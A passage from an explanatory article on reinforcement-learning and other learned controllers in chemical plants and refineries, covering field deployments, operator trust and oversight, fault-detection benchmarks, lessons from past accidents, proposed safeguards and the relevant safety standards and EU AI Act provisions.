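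maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a minute, a reward 100 minutes ahead counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant, where the reward was minus the total distance between the process readings and their setpoints. Companies usually want to save money or energy as well, so the reward has to express a trade-off. Suppose it subtracts 1 for each percentage point of level error and 2 for each tonne of steam. The policy will let the level drift by three points to save two tonnes of steam, because this avoids a penalty of 4 and adds one of 3. Engineers who want a different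 trade-off have to change the reward.

An algorithm can also learn from stored plant data, without a simulator. But the data contain no results for moves that nobody tried, and the algorithm may overestimate how well those moves would have worked. Such methods therefore often penalise moves unlike those in the data.

Imubit first fits a neural network to years of plant history, then uses that network as the simulator for hundreds of thousands of training runs, as Legrande and McCloud explain in PTQ. If operators rarely changed a setpoint, the network cannot learn what changing it does. Big West had to change how it stored its data because compression would have hidden some of the relationships in the data.

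### Two valves at Yokkaichi

At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly part of the chemical company JSR, a reinforcement-learning controller directly moves valves on a column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. The control-system maker Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

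Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, engineers trained the controller in a simulator built with plant data. For the next six months, the controller only recommended valve settings. Operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand.

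The controller then ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. Sakura said in 2026 that it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model, and had cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. That comparison does not show how much steam it would save over a better conventional controller, although the plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its DCS and APC.

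Four years without a problem is encouraging, but the failure rate could still be fairly high. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every 16 months. The column would have to run for 34 years without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 hours, HSE's limit for an ordinary control system. ENEOS staff are also building a new version of the model, and the old version's record would not prove the new one reliable.

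Operators can stop the controller and return to ordinary control, but during the 35-day test some were unsure when they should, much like crews who hesitate to use stop-work authority. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that the controller was moving the valves in ways operators had not thought of, and several telephoned to ask whether it was all right to stop it. The staff say operators are now comfortable with the controller.

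### Setpoints in refineries and advice from language models

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learned controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine solution to clean natural gas. Yokogawa reported initial results of 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity use and much less manual intervention, and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

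Imubit's optimizers mostly change the setpoints of existing controllers. In *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, Imubit's Allison Buenemann describes a debutanizer that often ran close to flooding. Operators would change one variable and wait a few hours for the result. The optimizer changes the heat supplied at the bottom and the temperature at the top together, and can send new targets every minute.

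If an optimizer of this kind stops, the loops beneath it can keep holding their last setpoints, but if a controller that moves valves directly stops, an operator or another controller has to take over.

| System | What it changes | Limits on it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valve openings | Written limits, plus the plant's existing alarms and interlocks | Operators |
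| Aramco, Fadhili | Acid gas removal; the announcement does not specify valves or setpoints | Safety functions of the existing control system | Not specified |
| Imubit in refineries | Setpoints in the APC or DCS | Limits set by plant engineers | Operators |

A controller can stay within its limits and still make the wrong moves. If engineers restrict the drum's valve to between 30 and 60 per cent open, at most 45 cubic metres an hour can flow out. At an inflow of 50, the drum will fill even with the valve at its upper limit, so the drum still needs a separate high-level trip.

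The results from all three systems come from vendors and their customers, who have an interest in success. The figures also vary between accounts. Legrande and McCloud report that Big West cut the safety margin on its diesel's flash point, the temperature at which the vapour can ignite, by about 4 to 5°F. Imubit elsewhere describes a cut from 5 degrees to 3. The two accounts may refer to different dates. To establish how much a controller saves, independent engineers would need to compare similar periods with it on and off, allowing for differences in feed and weather.

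Buenemann also describes a limit of learning from plant history. When changes at the crude tower altered the feed to the cracking unit, the optimizer's gains slowed until engineers retrained it on data from the new feed. A model predictive controller can have the same problem when its model no longer fits the plant.

Language models have a smaller role. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, says in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* that generative AI can provide recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". *Multimodal Cognitive Architecture with Local Generative AI for Industrial Control* describes a trial at a working concrete plant. A supervisor could ask in one query whether the plant could make a given amount and class of concrete by a certain time, instead of walking between several systems to find out.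 The trial concerned planning, and the answer did not move any equipment.

### What is hidden from the operator

Engineers can usually see every number in a learned controller's neural network and calculate its response to any readings, but they cannot easily tell what the numbers mean. A small network with 20 readings, two layers of 64 units and two outputs has 5,634 adjustable numbers. Together they form its rule, and no single number corresponds to an instruction such as "open the valve when the level is high".

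The controller's estimate of the plant state may be hidden too. In a material balance, the volume in the drum is a named quantity that an operator can check. A learned policy may choose control actions directly from sensor readings, without calculating that volume as a separate step. The policy that Abbas and colleagues trained took current and previous readings and earlier actions as inputs. If such a network forms anything like an estimate of the drum's contents, that estimate is spread across unlabelled internal values, so an operator cannot compare it with their own.

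Some products show more than this. Imubit's *AI technology for the most complex refinery processes* describes a control-room display of the controller's status, planned moves and forecast readings. An operator can see that the level reading is forecast to fall, but not whether the controller would behave differently if the gauge were stuck.

It is harder to find out why the controller made a particular move. The reward explains why it generally makes moves of a certain kind, but not why it opened the valve at 3:10 p.m. Engineers can investigate by changing one reading at a time and checking how the policy's output changes. Suppose the policy sets the valve at 50 per cent when the level reads 65. If it would choose 41 per cent at a level reading of 60, but would still choose 50 per cent at a different feed temperature, then the level reading drove the move. This test cannot show whether the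 reading was correct, and changing one reading alone may create a combination that never occurs in the plant.

### Explanations for engineers and operators

Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* presents "what-if" simulations as a way to "rationalize model decisions". Engineers change the conditions in an offline copy and watch how the controller responds. At Big West, operators also used it to practise handling feed changes and cooling failures, and competed for the best economic result. This can teach them what the controller usually does, but the simulated results come from the same learned model used to train the controller. If that model is wrong about a rare condition, the simulation will make the wrong response look sensible.

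Legrande and McCloud report that training and early involvement helped operators trust the system, but they do not compare operators who had the simulations with those who did not. Imubit also says Big West's operators used its controllers well beyond a goal of 85 per cent. High use shows that operators were willing to leave the controllers on, but not that they could have explained a strange move or recognised a bad one.

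At Yokkaichi, engineers trained the controller further if they found its behaviour hard to explain. This helped them before the controller went live, but an operator on shift needs an explanation of what the controller is doing at that moment.

Another approach is to put an interpretable model around the learned one. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, did this for the simulated formaldehyde plant. They built an influence diagram, a network of probabilities in which each node stands for something an engineer can name, such as a pressure, a fault or a decision. To find faults, the program calculates

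conflict = log(product of the readings' separate probabilities ÷ their joint probability)

Suppose the nitrogen supply to a tank is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time and its flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but the two occur together only 0.5 per cent of the time. The product of the separate probabilities is 0.0475, more than nine times the joint probability of 0.005. The conflict is therefore positive, which the program treats as a sign of a fault. It then searches for a fault that would make the combination unsurprising, such as a failed control valve, and reports it to the operator as the cause.

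In one scenario, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and a reinforcement-learning agent narrowed this to 5.6. If the agent's value had fallen outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range. The operator can read the reason for the range in the diagram, but not the reason for 5.6. The diagram also depends on what its designers thought to include. For one of the three scenarios, they found modelling the whole process infeasible and built a smaller model for that scenario alone.

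### AI advice in a simulated control room

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested this system on 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. Everyone worked with a simulated plant that had 80 alarms and on-screen procedures. Twenty-five people also had a box that gave the likely cause of a fault and the recommended action; the other 23 did not. Each person faced three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes.

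The researchers measured situation awareness by asking participants questions during each scenario and having them rate their own awareness afterwards. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.

| Measure | Group with AI advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, from questions during the scenario | Lower | Below 0.005 |
| Awareness, as participants rated it (10 items) | No significant difference | 0.10 or higher |
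| Total workload | No significant difference | 0.59 |
| Frustration | Lower | 0.02 |

People with the advice did worse on the questions but did not rate their awareness any lower. They may not have noticed what they were missing. They may also have had less need to follow the process, since the box showed them what to do.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the system can improve performance and reduce cognitive workload, but their ratings give little support to the claim about workload. Only one of the six ratings, frustration, differed significantly. If the six were independent and the advice had no effect, at least one would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level about a quarter of the time. The result for awareness is much less likely to be due to chance.

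We also learn little from the experiment about bad advice. Abbas and colleagues analysed data from 47 participants, treating the agent's suggestions as optimal and measuring how far people departed from them. A plant manager would also need to know how often operators follow a wrong suggestion, especially when they have paid less attention to the process. The box gave the cause and the action together, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the explanation helped or whether an instruction alone would have worked as well.

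Hsieh and colleagues (2012) had earlier obtained more favourable results with a rule-based system that helped 32 graduate students choose the right procedure for a fault in a nuclear plant. According to Abbas and colleagues, the system reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the researchers did not measure situation awareness, so the students may also have lost some of it.

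Researchers have since used the formaldehyde plant to look for early signs that an operator is struggling. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compares four ways of supporting operators and identifies behaviours that help predict a correct response to an alarm. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a statistical model predicted participants' performance from plant and screen logs with 95.8 per cent accuracy. How impressive that is depends on how many participants failed, because if nine in ten had succeeded, a program that always predicted success would have been 90 per cent accurate.

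Some researchers propose using predictions of operator failure to decide when the system should offer to take over part of the job. The operator would then have to judge the offer without easily seeing the controller's reasons, at a moment when the system has predicted that the operator will fail.

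## Which lessons from these accidents hold for learned controllers?

The lessons about false instrument readings apply almost unchanged to learned controllers, because they act on the same readings as operators. Operators' bad habits may matter more, since a controller trained on records of what operators did could learn them. None of these accidents involved a learned controller, so any account of what one would have done is an inference from how such controllers work.

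### Texas City with the outlet valve in automatic

The CSB's timeline of the start-up gives the tower's gauge reading and actual level at several times. A reading of 50 per cent meant the normal level of six and a half feet (2 metres). The last column of the table shows the valve opening that an ordinary level controller with a target of 50 per cent would have commanded. As in the drum example, the valve is 40 per cent open at the target and opens two more points for each point of level above it.

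| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading stood for | Actual level | Valve opening under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night shift's filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft (4 m) | 100% |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft (20 m) | 100% |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft (30 m) | 100% |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft (43 m) | 100% |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft (48 m) | 96% |

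Every reading was below the true level but above the target, and this rule opens the valve whenever the reading is above the target. The gauge read 97 per cent when the day shift restarted the feed, so the controller would have opened the valve fully, and the tower would probably not have filled. The outlet could carry the flow. Once liquid began to leave at 12:59 p.m., the outflow matched the feed within three minutes, although by then the weight of about 150 feet of liquid was helping to push it out.

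This result depends on how the gauge failed. If it had stuck at 40 per cent, the same controller would have held the valve only 20 per cent open while the tower filled. The crew might also have switched the controller off, because they would still have been worried about the furnace and the nearly full storage tanks.

### Habits in the training data

A controller trained to imitate the operators could have done worse than the simple rule. Operators had let the level run very high in almost every start-up since 2000 without an explosion. The training records would therefore contain many hours of high readings with the valve shut, and nothing marking this as a mistake.

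Suppose the records contain 40 hours of start-ups with the reading above 90 per cent and the valve shut. Normal running rarely produces such a reading, so it contributes only one hour, with the valve 80 per cent open. A policy that minimises the average squared difference from the operators' moves would then choose

valve opening = (40 × 0 + 1 × 80) ÷ 41 = 2 per cent

Records from years of good operation hardly affect the result because they contain so few high readings. Giving the policy a signal that marks start-ups would not help either, because the policy would then fit the start-up records more closely and keep the valve shut.

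Engineers could leave start-ups out of the training data, but during a start-up the controller would then receive readings that meant something different from those in training. In normal running, a reading of 78 per cent meant a level of 7.9 feet, and a falling reading meant that more liquid was leaving than entering. On the day of the explosion, the reading fell while the tower filled. A policy that had learned to respond to the trend might have closed the valve a little. If it also used the two flowmeters, it might have opened the valve. But normal running contains almost no examples of three hours of feed with no outflow, so nobody could predict the policy's response without testing it. Fault detectors have the same limitation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that training a detector in one mode of operation does not guarantee that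 it will work in another.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator does not learn by copying operators, but the simulator has to include instruments that fail. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes tests of AI models on a simulated plant that shuts down if the reactor reaches 175°C, the pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals or a vessel becomes too full or too empty. The simulator applies these limits to the plant's true state. In a real plant, interlocks rely on sensors, which can fail, as the high-level switch did at Buncefield. A controller can therefore do well in a simulator whose interlocks always work without being tested on the kind of failure that caused these accidents.

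### The other three accidents

Both false readings at Milford Haven looked normal, so a controller using only the debutaniser's instruments would have had nothing to correct, whether it was a simple loop, model predictive control or a learned policy.

A controller that also managed the naphtha splitter would have received readings of zero level and zero outflow from it, and might have made matters worse by trying to send it more liquid, the usual remedy for an empty vessel. Valve B was already commanded open, so the controller could only have tried this by pushing more feed through valve A, and all of that feed would have stayed in the debutaniser. Engineers could have prevented this by including stuck valves and false flow readings in the training runs, with a penalty for filling a column. The controller might then have learned to cut the feed. As with a written rule, its response would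 depend on whether someone had thought of the fault beforehand.

The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer. A policy trained on their simulator sessions would probably have learned the same habit, and so would one whose reward penalised a full pressurizer but not an uncovered core. The written rule that started emergency injection was right. The accident is therefore a reason not to let any controller, learned or not, override a protective system based on one level reading.

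The Toledo accident shows the danger of defining a controller's task too narrowly. Opening the naphtha valve lowered the level in the overhead drum but overfilled other vessels, so a controller rewarded only for that drum's level would have received more reward for opening the valve. Simple automation already has this problem, as when the refinery's crude pump kept up the total feed.

### How good control hides a growing fault

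A controller can also hide a fault while every instrument works. Consider a cooler that keeps a liquid at 60°C. Its water valve is 40 per cent open when the cooler is clean. Deposits then remove 6 per cent of the original cooling capacity each month, and the controller compensates by letting in more water:

valve opening needed = 40 ÷ fraction of cooling capacity left

| Months since cleaning | Cooling capacity left | Valve opening | Temperature on the screen |
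|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 60°C |
| 3 | 82% | 49% | 60°C |
| 6 | 64% | 63% | 60°C |
| 9 | 46% | 87% | 60°C |
| 10 | 40% | 100% | 60°C |
| 11 | 34% | 100% | Above 60°C |

An operator who watches the temperature sees no sign of trouble for ten months. By the time it rises, the valve is fully open, and the operator can only reduce the load or shut the unit down. A hot day may bring the trouble earlier and more suddenly. If it adds a quarter to the cooling load, the clean cooler needs its valve 50 per cent open, but after nine months the valve would have to be 109 per cent open, which is impossible.

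*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) defines "back-to-control" faults as those in which control returns the measurements to normal but some valves or other controller outputs stay outside their usual range. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark, includes one such fault. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes how the plant's cooling loop compensates for warmer cooling water by moving its valve.

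Ordinary control has always hidden faults in this way, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. With a single loop, the evidence is in one valve, which opens further each month. Model predictive control can spread the compensation across several valves. Instead of moving one valve by 24 points, it may move four by about six points each, and none comes near an alarm limit. Engineers can still use the controller's written model to calculate where the valves would be if the cooler were clean.

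A learned controller can spread its moves in the same way, but a policy that turns readings directly into moves contains no separate model for that calculation. Retraining is also risky, because if engineers retrain the controller on the last six months of data, the fouled cooler becomes part of normal operation. The same can happen when they refit a predictive model, but they can compare the old and new numbers, see that the cooler's effect has halved, and ask why. They could not see this by comparing two sets of several thousand network weights.

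### What learned models can detect

Learned models could also have helped the crews in these accidents. A program can compare hundreds of readings every minute, even during an alarm flood. At Milford Haven, a model trained on normal operation would have predicted a substantial outflow from the splitter whenever the meter showed liquid passing through valve B. The meter on the splitter's outlet read zero, and a program could have reported this mismatch within minutes, although the storm would have produced other mismatches too.

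Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested a method much like this on the Tennessee Eastman process. They fitted linear equations that each predict one sensor's reading from all the others, and raised an alarm when the combined error was too large. The method performed better overall than a neural network trained to reconstruct the readings and another trained on time sequences. For a step change in the condenser's cooling water temperature, accuracy ranged from 16 per cent with one statistical method to 99.7 per cent with the linear equations.

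The researchers summarise the linear method's accuracy as 80 to 100 per cent, but it scored between 65 and 70 per cent on five of the 17 faults in their results. They also left out three faults that are very hard to detect, including a sticking condenser valve, and did not give a false-alarm rate for each method. Accuracy means little without that rate, because an alarm that sounded constantly would be right 83 per cent of the time in the benchmark's usual test run. The plant in that run is normal for 160 readings and faulty for the next 800.

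F1, another common score, has the same weakness. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of faulty readings that set off an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On such a run, an alarm that never stopped would have a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 score of 0.91. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.896 for its best method. It also describes that method's false positives as low, which the F1 score alone could not show.

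A second study from the same French group shows how a detector can miss a fault that the control system has compensated for. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on fault-free data and measured how well its scores separated faulty periods from normal ones. The network averaged 0.77 over 20 faults, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.92 on a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling water, but 0.52 on both a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water and the step in cooling water temperature that the reactor's control loop compensates for.

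In the group's other study, all five methods detected that step with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The difference probably comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They cut the readings into two-and-a-half-hour windows and subtracted each window's average. Once the cooling valve has settled, subtracting the average removes the change in its position, which was the main evidence of the fault.

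The network also learned which sensors to combine, but only one or two of its 30 strongest links matched any of the 22 pairs of instruments known to affect each other. A simple correlation found six. Such a detector can detect a problem without reliably identifying its cause.

### From the benchmark to a plant

Detectors do much worse on real plants than on simulated ones. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two pilot-scale distillation processes at the Technical University of Munich. The data came from *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025). Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulated plant, and no method was best throughout.

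Few of these studies fix the number of false alarms in advance, as a control room would have to. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors, allowing each a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal readings. The test added artificial disturbances, designed to imitate an attacker, to recorded data from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility. On the simulator, the older statistical methods detected six of seven disturbances every time, while neural networks reached 89 per cent or better on only two. Detection rates fell on the real facility's data, and the neural networks did worst. The detectors ranked in a similar order on both, so a simulator may help a company choose between detectors even if it cannot show how well the chosen one will work.

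A rate of 0.1 per cent still produces many false alarms. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day, so

false alarms per day = 2,880 × 0.001 = about 3

If a detector makes about 2,900 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 3 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1 per cent would produce 29. Both numbers are small compared with the alarms a console already receives. But if the plant has a real fault of the kind the detector looks for once in 100 days, operators will get about 300 false alarms for every true one, even at the lower rate. They would learn to ignore the detector, as the crew at Three Mile Island learned to ignore a hot drain pipe. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001 per cent to bring the ratio down to three to one.

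Changes in operation make faults harder to detect. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that if a detector has one fixed definition of normal, a planned change can set off false alarms while a moderate fault goes undetected. The tower at Texas City filled during a start-up, which is a planned change of this kind.

A controller can detect that something is wrong without identifying a false gauge as the cause. *OperAItor* (2026) describes an experimental AI system that keeps a simulated chemical process running through faults. Its monitor confirmed a false pressure reading within one minute and a slowly failing valve after eight and a half minutes. Its diagnostic program ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios and in the top three in all 20. Some of the errors confused a false pressure reading with a blocked vent, which an operator would need to tell apart. A list of three possible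 causes could still help a crew that has considered only one.

The monitor gave no false alarms before the fault in any of four tests, but each test included only 15 minutes of normal running, or one hour in total. A monitor that averaged three false alarms a day would have an 88 per cent chance of giving none in an hour.

### Safeguards for a learned controller

The accidents and the examples above suggest several safeguards. No plant has tested them together on a learned controller, so the case for them is based on how the failures happened.

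- A trip should have its own sensor, which the controller does not use, and neither the controller nor its software should be able to change the trip's limit.
- The controller should receive measured valve positions and the readings of the next vessel downstream, so that its evidence of flow does not come from one meter.
- The screen should show a material balance calculated outside the controller, with an alarm when it disagrees with the level gauge.
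- It should also show how much further each valve can move, and how far its position has shifted at the same feed rate since the last maintenance.
- Engineers should test the controller with stuck gauges, stuck valves and start-ups before it goes live, and again after every retraining.
- Operators should practise taking over, both in the simulator and by running the unit themselves.

The controller's behaviour still matters when there is an independent trip. Suppose the trip fails one time in 100. If the controller lets the level reach the trip point once in 10 years, the vessel will overflow about once in 1,000 years. If the controller runs closer to the limit to save energy and the level reaches the trip point every year, the vessel will overflow about once in 100 years. Companies often install these controllers to run closer to limits, so they should count how often the trips act before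 and after installation.

For the fouled cooler, handing control to the operator when the valve is 100 per cent open is too late. A warning at 70 per cent would come after a little more than seven months, nearly three months before the valve is fully open. A controller that switches itself off when readings leave the range of its training data has a similar problem, because the operator must take over when the plant is behaving most unusually. It would be better for the controller to warn the operator first, hold the last safe setpoints if the lower-level control loops can do so, and show which readings were unusual.

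Managers can calculate the cost of practice. A plant with two shifts a day has about 60 shifts a month, so if each of four crews runs the unit without the learned controller for one shift a month, the company gives up about 7 per cent of the controller's savings. This would address Bainbridge's concern about lost skill and show whether the plant had drifted into a condition that only the controller could manage.

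Some plants may be able to use a learned policy that operators can read. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers in a written operating recipe and its simple controllers. The method needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the result is a list of steps and limits. An operator at Texas City could have read a step such as "open the outlet when the reading passes 60 per cent" and asked why the valve was shut. A recipe can still contain a bad number, but engineers can find it without guessing which combination of readings to test.

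### What the rules require

Current safety standards rely mostly on the equipment around a learned controller to keep the plant safe. IEC 61511 separates the basic control system from the safety instrumented system. A company can put a learned controller in the basic control system, but it cannot then claim much protection from that controller. HSE's limit on the protection claimed for ordinary control systems would also be sensible for learned ones, and its requirement for independent protection applies to any kind of controller.

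A learned trip would be much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI and functional safety more fully but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. A learned controller that runs the process closer to the trip point is in the second group.

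The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would probably not treat most refinery controllers as high-risk. One of the Act's two routes into that category is a list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but does not mention oil refining or chemical production. The same control software could therefore be covered at a power station or on a gas network but not on a refinery column.

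The other route covers safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, including those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. A learned device that protected a pressure vessel could fall under it, but a controller that only adjusts setpoints to save steam probably would not if separate trips protect the plant. This is open to dispute because the Act also defines a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A company would need legal advice on its own equipment and on the Act as amended in 2026.

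The amendments also give companies more time. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Those duties include human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and stop it. A stop button alone is not enough, because operators also need to know when to use it, and some at Yokkaichi did not.
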